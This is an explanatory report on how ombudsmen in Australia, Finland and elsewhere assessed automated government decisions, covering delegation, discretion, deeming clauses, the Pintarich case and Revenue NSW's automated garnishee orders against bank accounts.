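# Discretion and delegation in automated government decisions: what ombudsman investigations found

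## Public powers, discretion and the work of an ombudsman

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or to settle in practice, all or part of an official decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit, owes a debt, keeps a licence or pays a fine. Governments have done this for decades. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), for example, automated the registration of business names in 1999. Unlike decisions by a bank or an insurer, these decisions are subject to administrative law, which controls how officials use public power. *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the NSW Ombudsman to the state's parliament, explains that officials may do only what the law authorises, whereas citizens may generally do whatever it does not prohibit. An agency that automates a decision must therefore show not only that the results are accurate, but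 also that the decision is still the one the legislature provided for and that someone with legal authority still answers for it. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about government, have examined automated systems against that standard, chiefly in Australia but also in Finland, the Netherlands and the European Union.

### From the statute to the letter

People on JobSeeker Payment, an Australian unemployment benefit, usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, a person who misses these tasks without a valid reason collects demerit points, and enough demerits can lead to a "Penalty Zone". There, the person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two for the second. A third failure ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in *Automation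 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the usual payment was between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, depending on the household, against an estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

The power to cancel comes from section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. Parliament gave it to "the Secretary", the public servant who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Cancellations under the section stopped in July 2024 because DEWR had discovered legal errors in them, and it expects them to resume in early 2027.

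The Secretary cannot personally consider every job seeker's case, so the statute allows delegation, in which the office-holder named in the law formally gives a legal power to another person, the delegate. Section 234 of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) lets the Secretary delegate almost any of these powers, but only in writing. The delegate can be a public servant or an employee of an organisation that performs services for the government. For cancellations, the delegate works at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

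A decision may have no legal effect if the person who made it neither held the power nor had a proper delegation. Under a typical clause in another federal statute, reproduced on the legal database AustLII, a delegate's act counts as the office-holder's own, and the office-holder can still use the power personally.

The last step is sending the decision letter. Section 236 requires an officer's decision to be in writing, and a decision that someone makes or records on a computer counts as written. Section 237 allows the agency to give notice by posting a letter to the person's last known address, and the law presumes that the letter arrived in the ordinary course of the post unless someone proves otherwise. A computer can therefore lawfully record a decision, but separate legal rules determine whether it can make one.

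### Duty and discretion

Before 2022, section 42AF(2) left the Secretary no way out once two conditions held: the person had persistently failed to meet the obligations, and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. In April 2022 Parliament replaced "must" with "may". In shortened form, the two versions ran:

- Before: the Secretary *must* reduce or cancel the payment.
- After: the Secretary *may* reduce or cancel the payment.

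When a law says that an official "must" impose a penalty, the official has a duty to do so once the conditions are met. "May" gives the official a discretion, so even when the conditions are met, they still have to decide whether to penalise the person at all. An official explanation of a related welfare scheme, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), calls this choice "a further decision". Even after establishing persistent non-compliance, the Secretary can decline to find a serious failure if there is good reason.

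Statutes often place duties and discretions close together. In the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (2024), a later compilation of the same statute, section 37 requires the Secretary to grant a claim once satisfied that the claimant qualifies and that the payment is payable. Under section 40, the Secretary may reject a claim from someone who, after a formal notice, has not taken reasonable action to obtain a comparable foreign payment. A programmer who coded both provisions as "if the condition holds, produce the result" would get section 37 roughly right but remove the Secretary's choice under section 40.

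A provision can call for discretion without using the word "may". The NSW Ombudsman uses "discretion" more broadly than many lawyers do, to include any judgement on which reasonable people could differ, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". On that view, the old section 42AF(2) also called for discretion, because an official had to judge whether an excuse was reasonable before the duty to penalise arose. Similarly, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which is federal drafting guidance, treats a decision as riskier to automate the more it needs human cognition, and gives discretions and evaluative judgements as the typical examples. The safest decisions to automate are those where a plainly true or false fact dictates the result.

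Legislatures grant discretion because they cannot write a rule for every situation. In explaining the 2022 amendment, the government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person has failed to comply, and may have no good excuse, yet cancelling the payment would achieve little. The word "may" lets an official take this into account. Discretion also makes decisions somewhat less consistent, since two officials can treat similar people differently, and slower, since considering a case takes longer than applying a formula.

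An official who is given a discretion may not ignore it or fetter it. Fettering a discretion means applying a fixed rule so that individual cases are no longer considered. The NSW Ombudsman's argument for this is constitutional. When Parliament grants a discretion, it gives up some control over individual outcomes and chooses not to set a fixed rule, so an official who invents one overrides Parliament's choice. For the same reason, an official may not automatically follow someone else's instructions. The official can take advice, but must keep an open mind for the exceptional case.

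Agencies may still use policies and manuals. An agency that handles thousands of cases needs them so that outcomes do not depend on which official handles the file. Australian courts accept such guidance if it serves the purposes of the statute, leaves the full range of choices open and allows officials to depart from it. The NSW Ombudsman thought that some rule-based software that leads an official through the same questions as a manual might be guidance in a new form. But it worried that people tend to accept a computer's output uncritically, a problem that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had noted in immigration decisions as early as 2007. Unlike a manual, a program can also go straight from a finding to a penalty, such as cancelling a payment, which leaves no point at which an official could depart from the rule. The NSW Ombudsman concluded that discretionary decisions probably cannot be fully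 automated under current law.

### Four requirements for a sound decision

The NSW Ombudsman groups the requirements of administrative law under four headings when it trains public servants who are not lawyers. The office acknowledges that the headings simplify the law, but they are a workable checklist for decisions that involve a computer.

A decision is properly authorised if there is a legal power to make it, the person making it holds that power, and the decision stays within the power's limits, including the limits of any discretion. In the benefit example, section 42AF(2) provides the power, the written delegation gives it to the decision-maker, and the decision-maker must have a real choice about whether to cancel.

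Appropriate procedures include an unbiased decision-maker, a genuine chance for the affected person to respond, compliance with other laws such as those on privacy and discrimination, and reasons for the decision where the law or good practice calls for them. The NSW Ombudsman also suggests that people should generally be told about a machine's part in a proposed decision before it becomes final. It knew of no court ruling on the point, but reasoned that a person who would accept an official's view may well want to contest a computer's output, if only to make sure that a human has considered the case.

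Appropriate assessment requires a decision to answer the right legal question, rest on relevant material and be reasonable on the merits. Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme did not meet this standard. It averaged income data from the tax office over a period and treated the average as evidence that a person had received too much benefit. For people whose earnings varied, the average did not show what they had earned while claiming, which was what the scheme needed to establish. Because a program repeats this kind of mistake in every case it processes, it can affect more people than a single caseworker would.

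Adequate documentation means keeping enough records for someone else to check the decision later. When an agency uses software to make a decision, copies of the letter and the outcome are not enough. A reviewer may also need to know which version of the program was running that day and what the agency had changed since the previous version.

A decision must meet all four requirements to be lawful. A cancellation is unlawful if nobody considered whether to cancel, even if a properly appointed delegate recorded it in full and sent a clear letter.

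### What an ombudsman can do

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates how government bodies treat people. The institution began in Sweden. *The Ombudsman and the Rule of Law* (Barbour 2005) recounts that Australian governments adopted it in the 1970s, when the public was demanding cheap and quick remedies against official action. In 1973 a federal committee on administrative discretion expected an ombudsman to settle individual complaints and be "generally better at swatting flies than hunting lions".

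Most of the work begins with complaints, but people can complain about a decision without knowing that software was involved. People who complained to the NSW Ombudsman about a state debt collector knew that money had left their bank accounts, but not that an automated system was involved. Ombudsmen can also open an own-motion investigation, which needs no complaint. The federal inquiry into benefit cancellations was one. DEWR's Secretary told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the problem on 4 December 2024, a national welfare organisation raised its own concerns two days later, and the investigation began in February 2025. In *Public Statement Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said the aim was to test whether the decisions were "lawful, fair and reasonable". The inquiry took place in private.

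An ombudsman looks for maladministration, which is official conduct that is unlawful, unreasonable, unjust or otherwise wrong, whether or not a court has ruled on it. The New South Wales statute lists seven kinds, including conduct based on a mistake of law or fact, conduct with improper motives or irrelevant grounds, and failure to give reasons when they are due. Most courts would not go as far as one item on the list, under which conduct can be wrong even though it follows the law, if the law or established practice is itself unreasonable or unjust.

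Ombudsmen therefore consider fairness as well as legality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman divided its inquiry roughly this way. The first report examined whether the cancellations were lawful. The second, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined how the agencies put matters right for the people affected and how DEWR supervised decisions by private employment service providers.

Automation gives ombudsmen a further advantage over courts. Some rights to go to court depend on there being a "decision", and Australia's Federal Court has suggested that a decision generally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process. If a computer did everything, there may be no such decision to challenge. An ombudsman investigates conduct, which includes inaction, so the NSW Ombudsman can examine the choice to buy a system, the data and business rules behind it, how it was tested,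 and how staff use its output.

An ombudsman's main limitation is that it cannot order anyone to do anything. A court can set a decision aside, and in many fields a tribunal can go further and carry out merits review, which means deciding the whole case afresh. An ombudsman forms an opinion, makes recommendations and publishes a report, and then depends on the agency's cooperation and on political pressure. Agencies often accept recommendations quickly but are slow to act on them. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted every recommendation on the day the first report came out. One was to adopt digital safeguards for job seekers that Parliament had required in 2022. More than a year later, after a public consultation in September 2026, DEWR still had only a draft.

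### Three kinds of automation

The simplest systems apply fixed rules in code, such as "if x, then do y". Agencies use them to match records, calculate amounts and send out notices in bulk. In theory a person could check the rules against the statute, but some systems have grown too dense for anyone to follow from end to end. Even a short rule can omit a legal condition. In Western Australia, a court's case-management system automatically dismissed a creditor's claim after a period of inactivity, when it was too late to bring a new one. The state's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2018. Under the court rules, only cases on an "Inactive Cases List" could be dismissed, and the system did not keep such a list.

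Other systems produce a score or rating to guide an official, for example on the risk to a child or the urgency of a claim. Some are simple enough to use with pen and paper. The official keeps the legal power to decide, but how much that power matters in practice depends on whether they have the time, information and confidence to disagree with the score.

When a model is learned from data, no programmer writes the rule. The software adjusts the weight it gives to each feature until its predictions match the known answers in past cases, called training data, as closely as possible. It then applies those weights to new cases. People still choose the data and decide what counts as a good prediction, but the resulting rule may be very hard to put into words.

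These kinds overlap in practice. Since March 2020, New South Wales has used cameras to catch drivers holding mobile phones. A machine-learning model discards the images that show no offence, an authorised officer checks the rest, and the state's revenue agency issues the fines. It had issued more than 260,000 by November 2021.

Most systems that ombudsmen have investigated so far were simple and rule-based. Their faults usually came from mismatches between the code and the statute, which a lawyer and a programmer had a fair chance of catching by reading the two side by side.

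## Whether a computer can hold a delegated power

Even when a program matches the statute exactly, someone with legal authority must still be the decision-maker. The head of a department can delegate a power in writing to an official, but not to a program. Agencies can still lawfully use software in three ways. An official can use it as a tool. Staff can act in a minister's name under the Carltona principle, which might extend to some software. Parliament can also enact a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Each of these gives the decision a legal decision-maker, but none ensures that a person considered the case.

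### Why the delegate must be a person

Only a legal person can hold a statutory power. A legal person is a human being, or a body such as a statutory corporation that the law recognises as able to exercise powers and bear obligations. The NSW Ombudsman classes software as a legal object, not a legal person. This distinction depends little on intelligence, since a corporation has no mind of its own either. People act for a corporation under settled rules, and a court can order it to reconsider a case or pay compensation, but nobody can discipline a program or call it as a witness.

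A delegate also takes on the duties that come with the power, and a program cannot owe duties. Section 234 of Australia's social security statute accordingly allows the Secretary to delegate powers only to people. If the Secretary named a program in the instrument of delegation, the program would not receive any power.

### Software as a tool

A delegate can use a calculator, read a medical report or take an engineer's advice and still be the one who decides. The delegate can sometimes also adopt an expert's finding as part of the decision. Software that calculates a rate of payment or checks a date assists the delegate in the same way. It needs no special legislation, because the person who holds the power still exercises it.

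A problem arises when the official does little more than press a button. In the NSW Ombudsman's view, adding a human to the process does not make an automated discretion lawful. The official needs to see the material the program used, understand what its output means, and be free to reject it in practice as well as on paper. The process can still fail even if the statute names the right office-holder. Norton Rose Fulbright (2022), a law firm, reports that external legal advice found automated bank orders in New South Wales unlawful.

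### The Carltona principle

In 1943 a company called Carltona challenged the wartime requisition of its factory in England, partly because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Ministers have far more functions than they can perform personally, so Parliament must expect officials to act in their name, and the minister answers to Parliament for what the officials do. This differs from delegation because the official's authority is implied and the official's decision counts as the minister's.

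The NSW Ombudsman thought this reasoning was general enough to cover at least some uses of software, since Parliament does not intend an office-holder to carry out every step in person. But the principle rests on administrative necessity, so an agency cannot rely on it merely because a program would be cheaper or quicker. How far the principle might extend depends on the particular power.

The Carltona principle could plausibly cover a program that sorts applications or adds up periods of residence. It is much harder to apply to a program that chooses whether to penalise someone. In the Carltona case, an official exercised the judgement that the minister had no time to exercise. If a program replaces the official, nobody exercises that judgement. A heavy caseload shows that the minister needs help, but it does not show that Parliament accepted decisions made without anyone considering the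 case. An agency that relied on the principle for fully automated discretionary decisions would be taking a legal risk, because Australian courts have not clearly extended it that far.

### What a deeming clause settles

Parliament can remove some of this doubt by legislating. Services Australia lists one such provision, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, titled "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". Under this section, the Secretary can arrange for a program to be used for decisions under the social security law, and any decision the program produces then counts as the Secretary's.

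Similar clauses exist in other fields. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953*, as reproduced on AustLII, allows the Secretary to use computer programs, under the Secretary's control, wherever the Secretary "may or must take administrative action", which covers discretions as well as duties. British social security law is slightly different in that it allows a computer to make a decision if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

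Suppose a program cancels a job seeker's payment under section 42AF(2), the power described earlier. Section 6A deems the cancellation to be the Secretary's decision, so the job seeker knows whose decision to contest and the department cannot attribute it to the program. Without a deeming clause, the job seeker could argue that nobody with authority had cancelled the payment, and the department could argue that there was no decision to challenge.

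But the power to cancel is discretionary, so someone has to consider whether to use it. An agency could argue that section 6A meets this requirement too, because Parliament allowed programs to make the Secretary's decisions, many of which are discretionary, and the section would achieve little for those if a person still had to consider each one.

The narrower reading is more persuasive. A clause that attributes a decision to someone does not establish that the decision was a good one, or that its maker considered the right things. If the Secretary personally cancelled a payment without considering whether to, the cancellation would be unlawful, and it is hard to see why a program's cancellation, made in the same way, should be lawful because it is attributed to the Secretary. The broad reading would also remove much of the effect of the 2022 change from "must" to "may". The question matters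 in practice because the cancellations that have since stopped relied on section 6A.

The NSW Ombudsman warned in 2021 that general clauses of this kind could make agencies complacent, because officials might assume that permission to use a computer meant they had complied with the rest of administrative law. It also saw the clauses as a missed opportunity, since a legislature already amending a statute to permit automation could also specify how the system must be tested and whether people can opt out of it.

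### The letter nobody read

Where no deeming clause applies, the courts determine what counts as a decision. The leading example is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case that began with a phone call.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. The Commissioner of Taxation has a discretion to remit, or cancel, all or part of such interest. Pintarich's accountant asked for full remission. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who had authority to act in a Deputy Commissioner's name.

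The two men spoke in early December. As Pintarich remembered it, Celantano told him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to his bank. Celantano's note of the call, however, recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the tax office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included an estimated interest charge. He did not read it before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. In May 2015 the tax office refused full remission and asked for another $344,604.90. A year later it remitted part of the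 interest, and Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in the December letter and could not use it again.

All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the tax office had accepted the lump sum in full settlement. He still lost, two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he was allowed to remit it, because he wrongly believed that an internal limit of $75,000 bound him.

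An agency can therefore disown its own letter if it proves that the responsible officer never reached the conclusion the letter expressed. The recipient cannot know this when the letter arrives. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought this was "unlikely to arise very often" and that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter. On appeal, Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to hear either argument because he had not raised them at trial, where the office could have called evidence in reply. The case therefore leaves open whether either argument could hold an agency to its letter.

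### The dissent

Justice Kerr would have treated the letter as a decision. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the file and the authority, and he meant to send a letter. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a faulty transcript without reading it, the office could not have called the result "not a decision", and that using a template should make no difference. A tax demand from a dog catcher would be different, because a dog catcher has no power over tax.

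The judges also disagreed about whether the majority's test, which came from a refugee case, applied here. In the refugee case, a tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry on the same day that further submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the court only had to decide whether it had become final. Kerr thought it was a mistake to apply a general remark from that case to one where the mental process itself was in dispute. He pointed to a Western Australian case about two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one, the local council had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal. The majority replied that the polo case concerned what a review body could hear, and accepted that their own general statement might not suit every issue.

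Kerr's approach has the advantage of separating whether a decision exists from whether it is valid. A decision that nobody thought about would exist, people could rely on it, and a court could set it aside for legal error. On the majority's approach it may never have existed. The majority's caution has some merit, since the statute required the Commissioner to be satisfied of certain circumstances before remitting interest, and a stray sentence in a template does not show that anyone was. But the tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision made in error and therefore invalid, and it chose not to. The prediction that such cases would be rare is also doubtful. Celantano gave evidence that the office had "hundreds of template letters around". Kerr noted that several departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought the expectation that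 a decision involves a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

### How others have read the case

The computer in *Pintarich* composed a letter and did not assess anyone's claim. Commentators have nevertheless taken the ruling as a guide to fully automated decisions, because if a careless official's letter is not a decision for lack of a mental process, a program's unaided output seems even less likely to be one. The AUSPUBLAW comment *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) presents the two elements as requirements for any valid decision. That is somewhat firmer than the judgment, in which the majority described what is "generally involved" in a decision and applied it to one power in the tax legislation. The NSW Ombudsman said only that a computer's output might not be a decision.

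In judgments on immigration discretions, the Federal Court has also looked for an "active intellectual process" by the official, but to determine whether a discretion was lawfully exercised, not whether a decision exists. A deeming clause can supply a decision where there might be none under *Pintarich*, but it cannot show that an official went through an active intellectual process.

### Finland's automated tax assessments

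Finland's Tax Administration made automated decisions on a large scale without an equivalent of section 6A. Parliamentary Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin ruled on the practice on 20 November 2019 (EOAK/3379/2018). The legal scholar Markku Suksi describes the two cases behind the ruling in *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*. In one, a taxpayer's return contained a contradiction about the type of tax. The system sent automatic requests for an explanation, which did not resolve it, and then issued an assessment with a 20 per cent surcharge and a late-payment penalty. The taxpayer had already paid the tax, and the agency reversed the assessment after he asked for a correction. In the other case, the system sent groundless letters to 11,000 primary producers, such as farmers, threatening them with estimated assessments and surcharges.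 The Tax Administration said none of them had paid more tax as a result.

These were small parts of a large operation. Each year the agency sent about 300,000 automated reminders about missing returns and issued more than 112,000 assessments based on estimates, with surcharges of 25 per cent of the estimated tax. No human took part at any stage. People who rang the number on the letter reached staff who had played no part in the decision.

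Sakslin found the procedure unlawful, mainly because it had no basis in legislation. Finland's constitution requires the exercise of public power to rest on an act of parliament. The tax statutes mentioned automation only as a way of investigating cases, so the agency had in effect authorised itself to decide them automatically. She also relied on section 118 of the constitution, under which officials are answerable in criminal law and in damages for what they do in office. Read together with the requirement of a legal basis, section 118 presupposes that officials run the administration. If no official made an assessment, there is nobody to hold responsible under that section, and the legislature had not provided another way to assign responsibility.

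In 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, Finland's other senior supervisor of legality, examined automated benefit decisions by Kela, the national social insurance institution. Although he did not suspect that Kela had failed to protect its clients' rights, he concluded that the decisions lacked a sufficient legal basis, and Kela agreed.

### What the 2023 legislation allows

Finland's Parliament approved general legislation on automated decisions in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), the official Swedish-language text, adds a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act on decisions that close a case without anyone checking and approving them. According to a summary by the pension insurer Varma, an authority may automate a decision only to the extent that the matter requires no individual consideration. Authorities had 18 months to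 make existing systems comply.

The government also meant to exclude rules that a system learns from data. Sakslin supported this in a statement on the draft, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), from Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, the Ombudsman's office. But she doubted that the draft's term, "processing rules", would exclude them. She asked for wording that made clear that people fix the rules in advance and that the rules cannot change without human approval.

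In another 2019 decision, Sakslin criticised the tax agency for an automated decision that did not give the name and contact details of a person who could explain it. In the new chapter, according to Finlex, the legislature exempted automated decisions from the duty to name such a person. The draft did require authorities to tell people that a decision was automated, which Sakslin considered essential.

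Under the general law, a human has to decide a request for rectification, which asks an authority to correct its own decision. A separate Finnish Government bill on tax and customs proposed an exception for the Tax Administration, allowing it to automate decisions on some of these requests if they met the general conditions for automation.

### Responsibility for approving the system

The Finnish reform also tried to fill the gap under section 118. Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), a companion act, adds a chapter to the law on public information management. The draft chapter required authorities to define who was responsible for documenting an automated process, checking its legality and controlling its quality, and to adopt a formal decision before putting the process into use. The legal and technical assessment of the system would then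 be an official act for which an identifiable person could be held responsible.

Sakslin preferred this to what she called artificial arrangements, in which officials put their names to decisions that a machine has made. She argued that responsibility can arise as early as the design of a system. She wanted the duties written down precisely because of what recent prosecutions of officials had shown. If the rules did not say clearly who had which duties, it could be impossible to hold anyone at any level responsible, even when someone had broken the law. Fashionable titles such as "process owner" made this worse.

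The argument works well for simple rules. If the law grants a pension to everyone who reaches a certain age and has paid contributions for a certain number of years, the official who approves a correct program leaves nothing for another official to decide. A second official reviewing each file would only repeat the calculation. And if the program is wrong, it makes more sense to hold the person who approved it responsible than a clerk who never saw the code.

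The objection is that approving a rule is not deciding a case. Somebody at the Australian Taxation Office presumably approved the template that Celantano used, but nobody in court suggested that this person, who had never heard of Pintarich, had decided to forgive his interest. Likewise, anyone who approves a program that cancels benefits does so without knowing the people it will affect. They can provide only for circumstances they foresee, such as a job seeker turning up late.

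Automated systems can be designed to pass unusual cases to a human. This helps, but a program can detect only the kinds of unusual case its designers specified, and detecting a case does not ensure that a person reviews it. The Finnish tax system detected the contradiction in the taxpayer's return and requested an explanation, but then issued the assessment anyway because the process did not refer the case to a person.

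A human can also reconsider the decision afterwards, as happened in that case, but this protects only those who notice a mistake and complain. It also lets the agency impose a penalty before considering whether it should, when a statute that says "may" requires it to consider that first.

Whoever approves a system can and should answer for its faults, but approving it, even by signing its design documents, does not mean they exercised discretion in each case it processes. The Finnish legislation reflects this difference by confining automation to matters that need no individual consideration. The Australian clause that covers whatever an official "may or must" do has no such limit, which is one reason for proposals to prohibit automating discretion altogether.

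## Automated seizure of bank balances in New South Wales

Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt collection agency, can take unpaid fines directly out of people's bank accounts. The Fines Act 1996 says the agency "may" do so and contains no deeming clause. But from January 2016 to March 2019, software issued the orders to take the money without any official approving them. The agency later added an official to the process, but lawyers disagreed for years about how much thought that person had to give each order.

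### What the Fines Act allows

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. An employer might receive one for wages, or a tenant for rent. A bank owes its customers the balance of their accounts, so an order to a bank can empty an account. Only courts used to make these orders, after considering the debt and the debtor's circumstances. Since 1998 the state's fines agency has been able to make them itself. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), neither the minister who introduced the Fines Act nor anyone in the debate mentioned this power. Members talked mainly about suspending driver licences and seizing property. A garnishee order can be harsher than the seizure of property such as a television, because it may take money the debtor needs for groceries.

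The Act gives the power to the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who heads Revenue NSW and can delegate it to any state public servant. Three provisions govern its use:

- Under section 71(1), enforcement "is to be taken" if the person has not paid after formal notice, and the state either cannot suspend their licence or vehicle registration or has ordered this and waited 21 days.
- Under section 73(1), the Commissioner "may" make a garnishee order. The alternatives are seizing property and registering a charge on land.
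- Under section 73(2), the Commissioner may make the order "only if satisfied" that enforcement is authorised.

The Commissioner is therefore almost obliged to enforce, but can choose how. People can also apply for more time or ask the Commissioner to write off the debt, and there are special arrangements for people who are homeless, ill or in severe hardship.

### How the software selected people

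The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study agreed with Revenue NSW, describes the original process in detail:

1. The agency that issued the fine uploaded it to a database, the Fines Enforcement System. This generated an enforcement order and sent it by post or email, giving the person 28 days to pay.
2. On day 37, if the fine was still unpaid, the system asked the state's roads agency to suspend the person's licence or registration.
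3. Fourteen days after that suspension was notified, a second program, the Debt Profile Report, chose the next measure. It applied more than 130 rules to over 120 pieces of information about each person. To qualify for a garnishee order, a person had to be aged 18 to 70, owe at least $20 and have had no contact with Revenue NSW for 14 days, among other conditions.
4. Each night the system sent the four largest banks files listing names, birth dates, addresses and amounts.
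5. The banks looked for matching accounts and transferred the money, almost entirely by computer.
6. If an account held too little, the system waited 14 days before trying that bank again. If there was no account, it could try another bank. After a first order that recovered nothing or only part of the debt, it could send up to 16 more in a year.

Earlier letters warned people that enforcement might follow, but Revenue NSW did not tell them about a particular order before or after making it. They typically found out when they noticed money was missing. The Act permits orders without notice.

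The rules favoured bank orders because they often worked and cost very little to send. Senior executives approved the rules without a formal delegation to do so. The Act gives the Commissioner the choice between taking money, seizing property and charging land, but the rules largely fixed that choice in software before any case came up.

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010-11. It began sending them to banks electronically in about 2013, and the total reached 1,517,748 in 2017-18 and more than 1.6 million in 2018-19. These figures overstate the number of people affected, because Revenue NSW often did not know where someone banked and its system tried several banks in turn. The 2018-19 orders concerned about 237,548 people. According to *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, only 32,000 of those orders recovered any money, from 28,000 people. About 98 per cent therefore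 recovered nothing. The average amount recovered was $498, against an average debt of $2,088.

### Complaints and the first changes

Actionable complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011-12 to 220 in 2014-15. Most people did not dispute the fine but complained that they had found themselves unable to pay at a supermarket checkout or buy a ticket home. Some said that Revenue NSW staff had suggested borrowing from relatives. For a time, the agency's standard remedy was to refund $100 so that people could buy food.

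The Ombudsman opened an investigation in March 2016, and Revenue NSW made several changes while it was under way. In August 2016 it began telling banks to leave at least $447.70 in each account. This minimum rises with inflation and had reached $587.50 by April 2024. Revenue NSW also stopped adding a $65 fee for every repeated order. In September 2018 it introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them. Johnston dates the agency's hardship policy to May 2019, and the policy appeared on its website that November.

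These changes reduced the harm, but software was still making the orders. In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on whether the Act allowed this. Instead, in March 2019 the agency added an official to approve each batch of orders and decided that this removed the need for advice. The Ombudsman closed the investigation in May, but later commissioned its own legal opinion.

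### Why the original system was unlawful

James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford, two barristers, delivered their opinion in October 2020. They first considered section 73(2), under which the Commissioner may act only if "satisfied" that enforcement is authorised. Lawyers call this a subjective jurisdictional fact, meaning that the power does not arise until the authorised person has reached the required state of mind. The Act requires the Commissioner, or an authorised public servant, to be satisfied that the conditions for enforcement are met, even if a program has established that a fine is unpaid and that 21 days have passed. Between 2016 and March 2019, no such person considered whether the conditions were met.

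The second problem was that section 73(1) gave the Commissioner a discretion. Emmett and Pulsford thought it would be surprising if Parliament had compelled an official to take money held by a third party, a decision ordinarily made by courts. The Act uses the same word, "may", for the Commissioner's powers to order community service and imprisonment. Emmett and Pulsford accepted that the discretion was narrow in the cases the system handled, since some form of enforcement was effectively mandatory, but someone still had to choose a garnishee order over the other methods. Under the original system, they wrote, "it would not appear possible to identify any human decision-maker".

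They supported this with the mental-process test from *Pintarich*, but their argument did not depend on it. Even if a court accepted that a computer's output could be a decision, the Fines Act would still require an authorised person to be satisfied. The protected balance and the vulnerability model changed whom the software selected and how much it took, but not who decided, so they did not affect the problem.

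Parliament could have solved much of this by amending the Act. Emmett and Pulsford suggested that the Act set an objective condition instead of requiring an official to be satisfied. A program could then check the condition, because whether it was met would not depend on anyone's opinion. Revenue NSW could also have kept the Act as it was and changed its process so that an official really made the decision.

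### Approval by traffic light

The official added in March 2019 received a single document each day, the Check Summary Report, with a spreadsheet of the underlying data. The report showed a green or red light for each of 11 conditions that everyone on the list had to meet and 16 that would exclude a person, such as being dead or bankrupt. If every light was green, the official approved the whole list and the orders went to the banks. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people.

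The lights were almost always green because they showed whether the list met the rules the software had just used to compile it. A red light meant that the code had an error or that the rules used to compile the list did not match those used to check it. The official then removed the affected file and ran the report again. This was a sensible way to catch software faults, but it gave the official little reason to think about the people on the list.

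Emmett and Pulsford agreed that an official with the right authority was now making the orders, but they doubted that the official was reaching the state of mind that section 73(2) requires. For example, one of the green lights in the software's output referred to a period of 21 days. Counsel could not tell whether this was the statutory waiting period after the direction to suspend a licence, or whether the officials knew what it was. Counsel also doubted that anyone was exercising the discretion. In their view, an official who treats a computer's output as conclusive is not exercising a discretion, even if the output is split into a series of green lights. They also thought that an official could not authorise orders in advance, to be made whenever the software produced a certain result.

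Their standard was still fairly modest. They thought an official could approve orders against many people at once without opening every file, if the official had considered what kinds of information were being left out and reasonably concluded that this information would not change the decision. For instance, an official might decide to make the order whatever a person's age or finances. They also noted that a court might not overturn an order for this kind of error, since the Act required some kind of enforcement anyway. They were worried that the official might not be reasoning at all. NSW Ombudsman staff published the opinion in November 2021.

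### Whether ticking a box was enough

Revenue NSW revised the Check Summary Report twice. In May 2021 it added five more lights, including checks for pending applications, and it also added statements about the statutory conditions. In March 2022, after advice from the state's Crown Solicitor, it added an explanation of each light and a box for the official to tick to confirm that they had read and understood the report and were satisfied that enforcement was authorised.

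Emmett reviewed the new version with another barrister, Erin O'Connor Jardine, and concluded in May 2023 that it still did not comply with the Act. Nothing in it showed that the official understood the limits of the information on the page or had personally decided that an order was appropriate.

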